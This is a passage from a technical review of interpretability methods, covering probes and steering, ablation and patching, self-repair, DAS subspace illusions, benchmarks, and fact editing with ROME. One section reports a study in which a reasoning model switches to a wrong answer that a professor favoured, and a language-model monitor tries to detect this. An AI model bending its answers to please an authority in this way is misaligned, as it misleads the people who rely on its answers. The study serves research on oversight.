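By step 1,000, the variable could be read almost perfectly at every model size, while the larger models' own answers were barely better than guessing. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. Four of the five detectable effects were negative, all within the first 2,000 steps. The only positive effect, in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000. If steering had no effect and the combinations were independent, about two of the 48 would cross the threshold by chance. Five is not many more, although Xun argues that a cluster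 of four early negative effects is unlikely to be chance.

The null results from late in training are the most informative. Early on, the models could hardly do the tasks, so there was little behaviour to steer. By the end, the largest model could do them fairly well, but pushing along the probe's direction still made no measurable difference. The largest effect in the study was 0.016 logits, which would move an even choice between two answers to about 50.4%. This is below the typical noise level of roughly 0.03 logits for the two largest models, so the experiment can't distinguish a tiny effect from none in them. The isolated success at step 8,000 therefore deserves little weight.

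The meaning of the early readability is less clear, because the study has no untrained models for comparison. Part of the AUROC of 0.99 at step 1,000 may not come from training, since probes can sometimes read a variable from random weights, as with sentiment in BERT.

Xun's null results apply only to adding one direction at one site. Later layers may read the variable along a different direction at that site, and Xun did not test the difference of means, the direction that Sadeghi and Becker would suggest. The model may also carry the variable at other layers or token positions, which an edit at one site would leave unchanged. A weight edit, or an intervention trained to act at several sites, need not use the probe's direction. Xun says the results do not count against such methods, and defends the simple edit as the most direct test of whether a good direction for reading a variable is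 also good for writing it. The effects stayed flat across the strengths tested, so it is unlikely that the intervention was just slightly too weak.

The study was preregistered, but the results for its two main hypotheses, about how the onset of control shifts with model size and training time, were inconclusive. The finding that the variable could be read early but not steered describes the data rather than confirming a prediction. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

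### Choosing a layer

The evidence suggests that trained probes are a poor guide to *where* to steer, as well as to which direction to steer in. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep of Llama, the best truthfulness probe kept an AUROC above 0.93 from layer 8 to layer 28, while the steering effect of Δμ fell from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28. The variable could still be read from late layers, but changing it there had little influence on the answer.

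The best evidence that reading can guide steering comes from a measure based on the model's own output matrix. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies this matrix directly to the activation at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The layer's score is the share of prompts for which the correct next word ranks first. The measure requires no training, so it cannot pick up a pattern that only a newly trained probe would find.

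In Gemma 2 2B, Billa compared this score with the effect of steering by adding a difference-of-means vector at each of the 26 layers. The five groups of prompts covered arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the days of the week, word forms and analogies. Within each group, the rank correlation between score and steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87. Part of this correlation comes from depth, since both quantities rise towards the end of the model. With depth held constant, the correlation over all five groups together was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant.

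Trained probes classified the same material with over 93% accuracy at every layer, which made them nearly useless for choosing between layers. For sequences, steering at the layer with the best probe raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. For arithmetic, the figures were 0.113 and 0.130. With the final layer excluded because its scores there are unreliable, the logit lens picked a layer with at least 99% of the best possible effect in every group. But always steering at the second-to-last layer also achieved 79–100% of the best effect, so much of the logit lens's benefit can be had by simply steering at a late layer.

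The same score predicts which concepts a researcher can steer. Across 23 or 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe versus Asia and metal versus wood, its correlation with the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in each of five models. Some of that correlation comes from concepts whose score and steering effect are both about zero. Among concepts with a score above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma 2 2B. The score also failed to predict steering for some individual concepts. In Gemma, for example, whether a number is even or odd had a fairly good peak score of 0.27, but steering changed the probability of the target word by less than a percentage point because the difference of means did not point towards that word in the output matrix.

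Billa's explanation fits the two-number model. The output matrix contains a direction for each word, and a push raises a word's logit to the extent that it lies along that direction. The logit lens measures whether the activations are already organised along the directions the output uses, so it comes close to testing the premise about later layers. The measure works best for single-word answers at layers near the end, where little computation remains between the push and the output. It is less clear that it would work for a property such as the tone of a whole review. Billa did find a correlation of 0.95 between how well a layer separated harmful from harmless requests and how strongly steering there reduced refusals, but this was a demonstration on eight layers of one small model.

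The answer can vary widely even within one study of speech recognition. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, steered recordings from groups of speakers with high error rates towards groups with lower ones, hoping to reduce transcription errors. They checked whether the layers with the most accurate probes were also the best places to steer. The rank correlation was 0.004 for sex or gender labels in Whisper and 0.64 for age labels in HuBERT, where the best layers for reading and steering were adjacent.

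These experiments test a longer chain of reasoning than the film-review case, because the probe reads the speaker's sex while the outcome is the number of wrong words. Later layers could read the speaker's sex exactly as the probe does without using it to transcribe. In a third model, Wav2Vec2, one push raised the share of male speakers' recordings that the next layer's probe labelled female from 8% to almost 100%. The error rate went from 36.76% to 36.88%, well within the uncertainty. The largest improvement in the study, 0.68 percentage points, came from a setting where the probe's labels changed much less, although it was measured on only 36 recordings.

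Bourrel and colleagues chose the settings for their follow-up tests after an exploratory search and did not include systematic placebo directions. Their small improvements may therefore be partly due to luck, as may the close match between reading and steering in HuBERT. The failure in Wav2Vec2 is easier to interpret. Pushing along a probe's direction is almost certain to change the probe's output, so a change in that output is a poor substitute for measuring the behaviour.

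### Carrying a direction to another model

If reading and steering depended on the same direction, a direction taken from one model should do both jobs about equally well in another. Sadeghi and Becker tested this by fitting a linear map M between the activations of each pair of models on neutral text. A steering vector is a movement, so they carried it forwards with the map from model A to model B:

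v_B = M(A→B) v_A

A probe is a rule for scoring activations. To use A's probe on B, one has to translate B's activations back into A's space and score them there, which gives

w_B = M(B→A)ᵀ w_A

Probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC in all twelve combinations of model pair and variable. The difference of means kept 44–93% of the target's own steering effect, less than the probe did in eleven of the twelve. But AUROC has a ceiling at 1, which favours the probes in this comparison, and on a scale without a ceiling, the probes kept more in nine cases. The maps also fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts rather poorly, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. The probes tended to keep more, but nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive by the criteria Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance, so the difference is not established.

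The choice of formula had a larger effect. With the steering formula, Gemma's Δμ kept 62–81% of the target's own effect in Llama and Qwen. With the probe formula, the same vector had almost no effect in those models, and a slightly negative one in two cases. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a direction has one meaning for both reading and writing.

Billa's measure transfers between models more easily, because only the ranking of concepts has to carry over, not a direction. Scores from Qwen 1.5B had a correlation of 0.85 with how well concepts steered Llama 8B. A researcher could therefore use a small model to choose which concepts to try in a larger one, then compute the steering vectors in the larger model.

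### When reading is a useful guide

Reading a variable is most useful for steering when the method uses the activations in the same way the model does. The logit lens does this for one-word answers in a model's last layers, where it is a good guide to which layers and concepts to try. A probe trained only for accuracy is a much worse guide, especially when it scores well at nearly every layer. It is worse still when the outcome differs from the variable the probe reads, for example when the probe reads the speaker's sex but the outcome is transcription errors.

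A researcher who has a good sentiment probe should therefore treat w as one candidate steering direction and compute Δμ from the same texts as another. The texts should resemble the prompts to be steered, and the comparison should hold the side effect constant and include a null with scrambled labels. If w fails, that alone does not show that the model ignores sentiment. In the two-number model, steering with w can have a quarter of the effect of steering with Δμ even though the later layers depend entirely on sentiment.

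## Localising a function within a model

When changing layer 12 alters a model's film reviews, researchers often say they have localised sentiment there. "Localised" can mean three things, each requiring different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The site contributes to the behaviour | Removing the site's contribution weakens the behaviour |
| The site is enough for the behaviour | Restoring the site alone brings the behaviour back, or the behaviour survives the removal of everything else |
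| The site is the only place, or the privileged one | The same tests fail at comparable sites, and the unmodified model uses this one |

Researchers usually call a site necessary if removing it weakens the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour by itself. Both words imply more than the tests show. If ablating a head lowers a logit difference by 40%, the model still produces 60% of the difference without it, so the head is not necessary in the ordinary sense.

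Ablation tests necessity. Patching can test necessity or sufficiency, depending on its direction. Noising tests necessity by patching a normal run to see whether the behaviour breaks, while denoising tests sufficiency by patching an altered run to see whether the behaviour returns. Denoising is a lenient test because the rest of the model keeps running and may produce most of the behaviour. A stricter test ablates everything outside the proposed site and checks whether the behaviour survives.

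In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) score removal and recovery of an effect separately. They gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 copies of the letters B and C in varying proportions and measured how the proportion shifted the model's preference between two answer words. When the Bs came first, zeroing a single attention head removed 91% of the shift, and replacing the head's output with its average from the opposite proportion reproduced the shift with a score of 0.97 out of 1. When the Cs came first, the same head scored only 0.13 for recovery, and a set of 12 heads chosen for that order removed 66% of the shift. Calling the single head "the head that compares the counts" would therefore overstate the result. They also warn that recovery inside the full model does not prove that the chosen heads would be enough without the rest.

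### Lesions, stimulation and double dissociation

Neuroscientists have long faced the same problem. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to applying their standards to neural networks, compares ablation to a lesion, and steering and denoising to electrical stimulation. A lesion tests whether a brain region matters for a function, and stimulation tests whether activity there can produce it.

Neither shows that the region is specific to that function. Cutting a factory's power line stops production, but the line does not manufacture anything, and a component that many computations pass through can look important for each of them. The usual remedy is a double dissociation, as in these invented results:

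| Ablation | Accuracy on sentiment | Accuracy on factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Component A | 60% | 89% |
| Component B | 88% | 55% |

Damaging B harms factual recall, so the result for A cannot be explained by sentiment being the more fragile task, which any damage would harm first. Together, the two results are good evidence that A and B do different things. They do not show that A is the only component that handles sentiment, since another component might contribute just as much.

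### Two redundant components

Suppose two components, A and B, each output 3 when a review is favourable and 0 when it is not. A later component combines their outputs in one of two ways. In the redundant model, it adds them but caps the total at 3, so either component is enough. In the joint model, it outputs only the amount by which their sum exceeds 3, so both have to be active.

| Intervention | A | B | Redundant model | Joint model |
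|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, favourable review | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None, unfavourable review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restore A in the unfavourable run | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In the redundant model, ablating either component alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the behaviour completely. A researcher who tested components one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising suggests the opposite, since restoring A alone brings back the full output. In the joint model, each component looks indispensable under ablation and useless under denoising.

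Ablating B and restoring A produce the same state, with A at 3 and B at 0. The tests disagree only because one compares this state with the favourable run and the other with the unfavourable run. Running both is therefore much more informative than running either alone, though a researcher with hundreds of components can't test every combination.

A similar pattern occurs in real models. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small does the two-name task that Asiaee later used. The model reads a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then has John giving someone a drink, and it should answer "Mary". The model still did well when they ablated any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later MLPs together. Redundancy would explain this, but so would an accumulation of small losses, or the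 general disruption from removing 11 of the model's 12 MLPs at once.

### Backup heads and self-repair

A more awkward kind of redundancy appears only after the ablation. Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, and others use this to steer the attention of later heads, called name movers, away from "John". The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

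When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, heads that normally do not copy the name began copying it. The researchers called these backup name movers. In the redundant model above, B's output is the same whether or not A is present, so a researcher could notice B by watching a normal run. A backup head would be much easier to miss, because it takes on the role only when the main heads are gone. *The Hydra Effect* gave this kind of compensation its name, and researchers also call it self-repair.

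Suppose the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" is 3, and one name mover head contributes 2 of it. Ablating that head makes a backup head contribute an extra 1.5, so the difference falls only to 2.5. The measured effect is 0.5, a quarter of the head's normal contribution. Both numbers are correct, but 0.5 measures how much the output depends on the head once the rest of the model has reacted, while 2 measures the head's direct contribution to the normal output.

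Researchers can measure the head's direct contribution with path patching, a technique from the same paper. It changes the head's output only along chosen routes, such as those that lead to the logits without passing through another attention head. The later heads still receive the normal value, so they have nothing to compensate for. Researchers can also ablate the suspected backup together with the target, as *Causal Interventions*, a set of online notes, recommends. In the example, this lowers the difference to 1, an effect of 2. This second method works only for backups the researcher already suspects.

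Self-repair also makes it harder to say what belongs to a circuit, the set of components responsible for a behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit could do the task as well as the whole model (faithfulness), whether it contained everything the model uses (completeness), and whether it contained anything unnecessary (minimality). A simpler circuit with fewer heads was also faithful, so testing faithfulness alone would not have revealed the missing heads. The full circuit did considerably better on the other two criteria but still failed the hardest tests. Asiaee later found that sets of 13 heads and of 3 heads each restored more than 95% of the behaviour on the same task, which also suggests that faithfulness alone cannot establish which heads belong to the circuit.

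### The replacement value

An ablation result also depends on what replaces the removed activation. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on the average activation as a constant. They instead used average activations from sentences with three unrelated names. Every original sentence repeats a name, so an average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name occurs twice, which is part of what the model needs. They averaged only over sentences built on the same template, which kept the grammar intact.

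No replacement for a component's output is completely neutral. The component may never output zero or its average value, and an activation copied from another input has occurred before, but perhaps never alongside the other activations in the current run. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends stating the type of ablation as part of the claim, because "necessary under zero ablation" and "necessary under resample ablation" are different findings. The evidence is stronger for a head that passes both tests than for one that passes only the first.

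### Patching through a dormant pathway

A researcher may want a finer location than a whole head or MLP, such as a single direction in its activations. To patch along a direction v of length 1, the researcher replaces only the part of the activation h that lies along v with the corresponding part of a source activation s:

h := h + (v·s − v·h)v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training v until the patch makes the model behave as if a chosen variable had changed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass this test even though the model does not normally use it.

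Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 2 × (second unit) + (third unit)

The third unit carries the signal. The first is disconnected. It varies with x but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant; it could change the output but is always 0. If x is 1 and the source input is 5, patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should.

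We can also patch along the direction that mixes the first two units equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and the original differ by 4 in the first unit and by 0 in the second, so v·s − v·h = 4/√2. Patching along v therefore adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units, which become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, though neither of the units it changed carries the signal in a normal run. It takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected first unit and adds part of it to the dormant second unit.

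This can easily happen in a transformer's MLP. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix reduces to 768 numbers before they enter the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on later computation. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A successful patch makes the model predict "John". They searched in the MLP of layer 8 (counting from 0) and in the residual stream just after it, then repeated each patch without the disconnected part of the direction.

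| What they patched | Drop in logit difference | Predictions that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of 100% would leave the model with no preference on average between the two names. In the MLP, the single direction had a sizeable effect, but copying *everything* in the MLP had a small opposite effect. Removing the disconnected part should make no difference if the model uses the direction, but it eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction did well in both comparisons, although the second is less exact there because no direction in the residual stream is completely disconnected. The experiment instead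 removed the part that does not affect where the main name movers attend.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test sentences had new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction in its activations, with a stronger effect than before. This control counts more heavily against the idea that the MLP stores the variable. The success of DAS at a site is therefore weak evidence that the model learned to use that site.

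### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the researchers who developed DAS, disagree with this account in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things. They argue that activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, so even a good direction can have a large disconnected part.

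They try to show this by applying the test to the small network's third unit, which carries the signal. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and the part that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that shorter vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, which is 20% of the intended change. By this test, the good direction would count as an illusion.

However, the calculation depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line through the vector, which means rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, so nothing is lost. (This calculation contradicts a footnote in the reply, which says that rescaling would make the loss larger.) The remaining part of the dormant direction lies along the same line, so it also gives 5 after rescaling. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the good direction's 1.8. The test therefore does not single out the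 dormant direction in this network, with or without rescaling.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction between the directions is artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes of the hidden layer can swap their roles. In GPT-2, the same rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model. The small network therefore shows how the effect can arise, but the evidence that it matters has to come from GPT-2.

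Wu and colleagues also object to that evidence. The MLP patch switched only 4.2% of predictions, which they would call a failure to find anything. They point out that a percentage drop in logit difference can exaggerate tiny changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference drops by about 50%, but the model's answer stays the same. The warning is fair, but the logit difference in this experiment started at about 3.5, so a 46.7% drop is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues note that several components often contribute to the same signal, and that three contributions of this size would reliably switch the answer.

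The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues used DAS to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way may only have learned to produce one particular answer, so its success says little about where the model stores locations. (Whether a located site is the best place to edit a fact is a separate question.)

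The two groups largely agree on where GPT-2 handles the order of the names. Wu and colleagues trained their own DAS directions and intervened on them at several sites. This switched 70% of predictions in the residual stream after layer 8, 48% in the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and only 4% in the MLP. Each head on its own gave 0%, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%. The function looks well localised by layer but is spread across heads.

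Much of the remaining dispute is about what a successful patch shows. Patching the MLP direction changes the output, which supports the claim that a researcher can influence the behaviour from there, but not the claim that the unmodified model sends the information through that MLP. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge one alternative, that the MLP contains two representations of the variable whose effects normally cancel. They consider this implausible as a general explanation because their results suggest that such directions exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate.

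### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

Results like these are hard to compare when every paper chooses its own task, ablation and score. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to standardise these choices. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables. Its tasks include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and its main models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B.

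The circuit track ablates every connection outside a proposed circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (whole model's score − fully ablated model's score)

The benchmark requires each method to propose circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. The first score is the area under this curve, which rewards methods that find the components that help most. The second is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, where 0 is the best score. It also penalises a circuit that does better than the whole model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Such a circuit might be useful, but it doesn't accurately describe what the model does.

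On the second score, random circuits got about 0.7. The method that did best on average scored between 0.00 and 0.22. It estimates the effect of patching each connection from gradients instead of carrying out every patch. Measuring each patch exactly was surprisingly unreliable, scoring 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen 2.5 0.5B. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked the true connections worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow, and that testing connections one at a time can mispredict the effect of removing many together. One-at-a-time testing makes this error on the redundant model with components A and B.

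The ablation method also affected the score. On the name task in GPT-2, a simpler gradient-based method scored 0.03 when it patched in activations from altered prompts and 0.28 when it used average activations. In Qwen the scores were closer, at 0.16 and 0.19. The benchmark gives altered prompts some advantage because its evaluation also uses them.

The track for variables requires a more specific match. In the multiple-choice task, for example, the hypothesis is that the model works out the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. The benchmark patches from a question with a different correct position and different letters. The model should give the original question's letter at the transferred position if the patch carries the position, and the other question's letter if it carries the letter.

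In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the whole residual stream at the best layer gave the predicted answer 100% of the time for the letter but only 69% for the position. A direction-finding method can do better because it can change one variable without changing the other. DAS, one such method, reached 99% for the letter and 93% for the position. It generally did best across the track, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that used the hypothesis to construct its features. Latents from sparse autoencoders were generally no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

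No method convincingly found the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Patching the carry value from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32, but such predictions were correct no more often than chance in Gemma 2 2B and only slightly more often in Llama. These models may not add by carrying, or they may represent the carry in a form the methods cannot detect.

These results date from the benchmark's release in April 2025. They are useful for choosing a method, but a high score does not show that a site is the only one that performs the function. The circuit track tests whether a small set of connections is enough to perform it, and a different set might score just as well.

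### Seven tests without a stable site

A behaviour can be strong and easy to detect even when nobody can find where it comes from. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model 398 multiple-choice questions. In one version, the prompt said that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The model chose that answer in 112 cases, including 48 where it had been right without the professor's opinion. Another language model, asked to tell swayed answers from unswayed ones, got all 22 of its test cases right, but checking only whether the final answer matched the professor's would have worked equally well.

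The experiment then tested where in the model the professor's opinion takes effect. It patched activations from the run without the professor into the run with the professor and measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right answer. Restoration uses the same formula as Asiaee's recovery score, applied to the logit of the right answer minus that of the professor's answer.

A patch might push any run towards the right answer. Li and colleagues therefore subtracted the average restoration in control cases, where the model had ignored the professor, from the average in cases where the professor had swayed it.

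Li and colleagues ran seven tests. Some compared swayed cases with matched controls, checked whether the position of the professor's answer explained the effect, or patched after the model had finished its reasoning. Another chose candidate layers on separate data. Only a scan over six layers and the last 24 token positions found more restoration in the swayed cases than in the controls. The scan covered 144 combinations of layer and position, and the best of that many can easily look good by chance. When they patched the sites the scan had picked, restoration was lower in the swayed cases than in the controls. The same happened in a test that chose sites on some cases and evaluated them on others.

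The failed follow-ups are good grounds for rejecting the sites from the scan, but much weaker evidence that no compact mechanism exists. The scores cut off restoration below 0 and above 1, and their denominator, the gap between the two unpatched runs, varied from case to case. A negative difference therefore does not mean that the mechanism is weaker in the swayed cases. The professor's influence might depend on many sites at once, as in the joint model, where restoring one component has no effect. Or it might pass through a single site that the tests did not cover.

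## What localisation and successful intervention say about each other

Researchers usually locate a function because they hope to change it, and they often treat a successful change as evidence that they located it correctly. These are two separate inferences:

1. The function is located here, so this is the place to intervene.
2. Intervening here worked, so the function is located here.

Using localisation to decide where to intervene can fail because other sites work just as well, or because the located site does not respond to the kind of intervention available to the researcher. Inferring localisation from a successful intervention fails if a similar intervention would have worked at many other sites. Research on how models recall facts has relied on both inferences.

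### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where a model recalls facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researcher records every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, so that the model usually no longer answers "Seattle".
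3. In the restored run, the subject stays noisy, but the researcher sets one activation back to its clean value and lets the model compute the rest.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" from the corrupted run to the restored run is that activation's indirect effect.

In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Because a single layer contributes little, each MLP or attention restoration covered several neighbouring layers. The result therefore identifies a region of the model rather than a particular layer.

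Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well.

### The ROME edit

To test this account, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). An MLP's second matrix W turns the MLP's hidden activations k into an output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a memory, in which k is a key that represents the subject and v is a value that represents what the model knows about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

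1. Find the key. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, and average the hidden activations at the name's last token. Call the average k\*.
2. Find the value. Use gradient descent to find an output v\* that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty discourages changes to the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a", so that it still treats the subject as the same kind of thing.
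3. Write the pair into the weights:

W := W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*)

After the edit, the key k\* produces exactly v\*. Any other key z receives a fraction of the same correction:

fraction = (C⁻¹k\*)·z / (C⁻¹k\*)·k\*

The matrix C describes which keys are common in Wikipedia text, and its purpose is to protect them. In an invented example, k\* is (1, 1) and the first number in a key is typically twice as large as the second, so C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An unrelated key of (2, 0) then receives 0.5/1.25, or 40%, of the correction. Without C, the key would receive 2/2, or all of the correction.

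On a standard set of factual questions, ROME made GPT-2 XL give the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so producing the new answer is weak support for the memory account. Meng and colleagues relied more on the finding that the edits carried over to rephrased prompts without spreading to other subjects.

ROME's second step uses gradient descent to search for an output at the chosen layer that makes the model say "Paris". Such an output may exist at many layers, so ROME may succeed even at a layer that the model does not use to recall the fact.

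### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing a particular fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. They used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, and 652 facts that it knew. For each fact they measured the tracing effect at several layers, as a share of the drop in probability that the noise caused, and applied ROME at the same layers. Their main measure of edit success was the rewrite score:

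rewrite score = (probability of new answer after edit − probability before) / (1 − probability before)

The correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. If a fact is easiest to change where it is stored, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, for instance in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits in the usual layers still changed them.

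These figures need careful interpretation because nearly all the edits worked. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. That left little variation for tracing to predict, and much of what the choice of layer explains is probably just the failure at layer 28. But the high success rate cannot account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues found much the same with other measures of edit success, with GPT-2 XL and with a second dataset. They also tried three other editing methods and several other kinds of edit. Across all these combinations, layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even though much of the variance remained unexplained.

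The other kinds of edit included erasing a fact and strengthening one. The partial exception was Fact Forcing, in which the researcher adds noise to the subject's name, as in causal tracing, and edits the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the noise. With fine-tuning as the editing method, tracing explained about 3 extra percentage points of variance, compared with about 1.5 in the other experiments. The relationship was statistically clear but too weak to help choose a layer. It suggests that localisation is more informative when the localising experiment more closely resembles the intervention.

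Hase and colleagues explain the main result by the way information builds up in the residual stream. An edit at one layer can override what other layers add, so "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues make a similar conjecture, citing evidence that a transformer's layers can change places with little effect on its behaviour. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage, which would make it surprising if a fact could enter the stream almost anywhere, and they leave this puzzle open.

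Causal tracing still has some use despite this result. Its results, averaged over many facts, pointed to MLPs at the last token of the subject's name, and ROME does work better at that token than at others. But tracing did not identify the best layer to edit for a particular fact.

### Later work on where to edit

Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, applied ROME to GPT-2 XL at a software toolkit's default layer. This is reasonable if edits succeed over a broad range of layers, but in that case a successful edit is no evidence of where those judgements are stored.

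Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, repeated both the causal tracing and the editing in masked diffusion models. Unlike ordinary language models, these start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. Causal tracing found the same early site as in ordinary language models, the MLPs in early to middle layers at the subject's last token, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. Edits also worked best at that token and in a similar range of layers. The two ranges overlapped but did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying edits directly.

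Park and Jo also found that a good location is not enough for an edit to succeed. Edits with one-token answers worked about as well as in ordinary models, but edits with longer answers failed much more often. Suppose a researcher wants the model to say that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami. The editing method finds a value that makes the model predict "Inter" and "Miami" when both are blank. During generation, however, the model fills in one word first and then has to predict the other from a half-finished answer, which the edit was not optimised for. When Park and Jo included half-finished answers in the optimisation, they recovered much of the lost performance, which shows that the site was suitable.

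Finer localisation may still help. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of whole layers, and reports better edits and less damage to related facts than methods based on causal tracing, though with some loss of fluency. The paper compares complete editing methods, so this result by itself does not show how much of the gain comes from choosing better sites.

### A located site that resisted steering

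Hase and colleagues found that edits could succeed away from the traced site. A site can also pass a localisation test but not respond well enough to steering. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, tested the whole sequence from localisation to control in a transformer with 25.7 million parameters. The model read made-up data about two quantities, X and Y, and predicted what Y would be if someone set X to a given value. In some of the artificial worlds that generated the data, the correlation and the causal effect had opposite signs, so X and Y might rise together even though raising X lowered Y. On new worlds of this kind, the model tended to follow the correlation, although a probe could read the causal structure from its activations.

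Xun set the thresholds and wrote out the possible conclusions before collecting the data. The localisation test replaced middle-layer activations at the tokens that hold the observations with those from a matching run in which the right behaviour was not suppressed. At the best site, this restored an average of 89% of the behavioural shift, compared with the required 50%.

In practice there is no matching run to copy from, so a working system would have to detect when the model needs help and construct the intervention from the prompt. In calibration, the detector raised no false alarms on the validation data. On new data, it fired on about 7% of the cases that needed no help and on none of the 2,400 generations that did. The steering vector was never applied where it was needed, so the results looked the same as if it had been applied and had no effect. Xun initially recorded the failure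 as a problem with the steering, and corrected this only after inspecting the individual records.

Xun then removed the detector and steered on every input. To measure the effect, the study fitted a straight line across 50 worlds with misleading correlations:

model's response = a × true causal effect + b

Ideally, a is 1 and b is 0. A large b means the model has a constant pull towards the answer the correlation suggests. The preregistered target was b ≤ 0.08.

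| Dose | b | a |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.382 | 0.824 |
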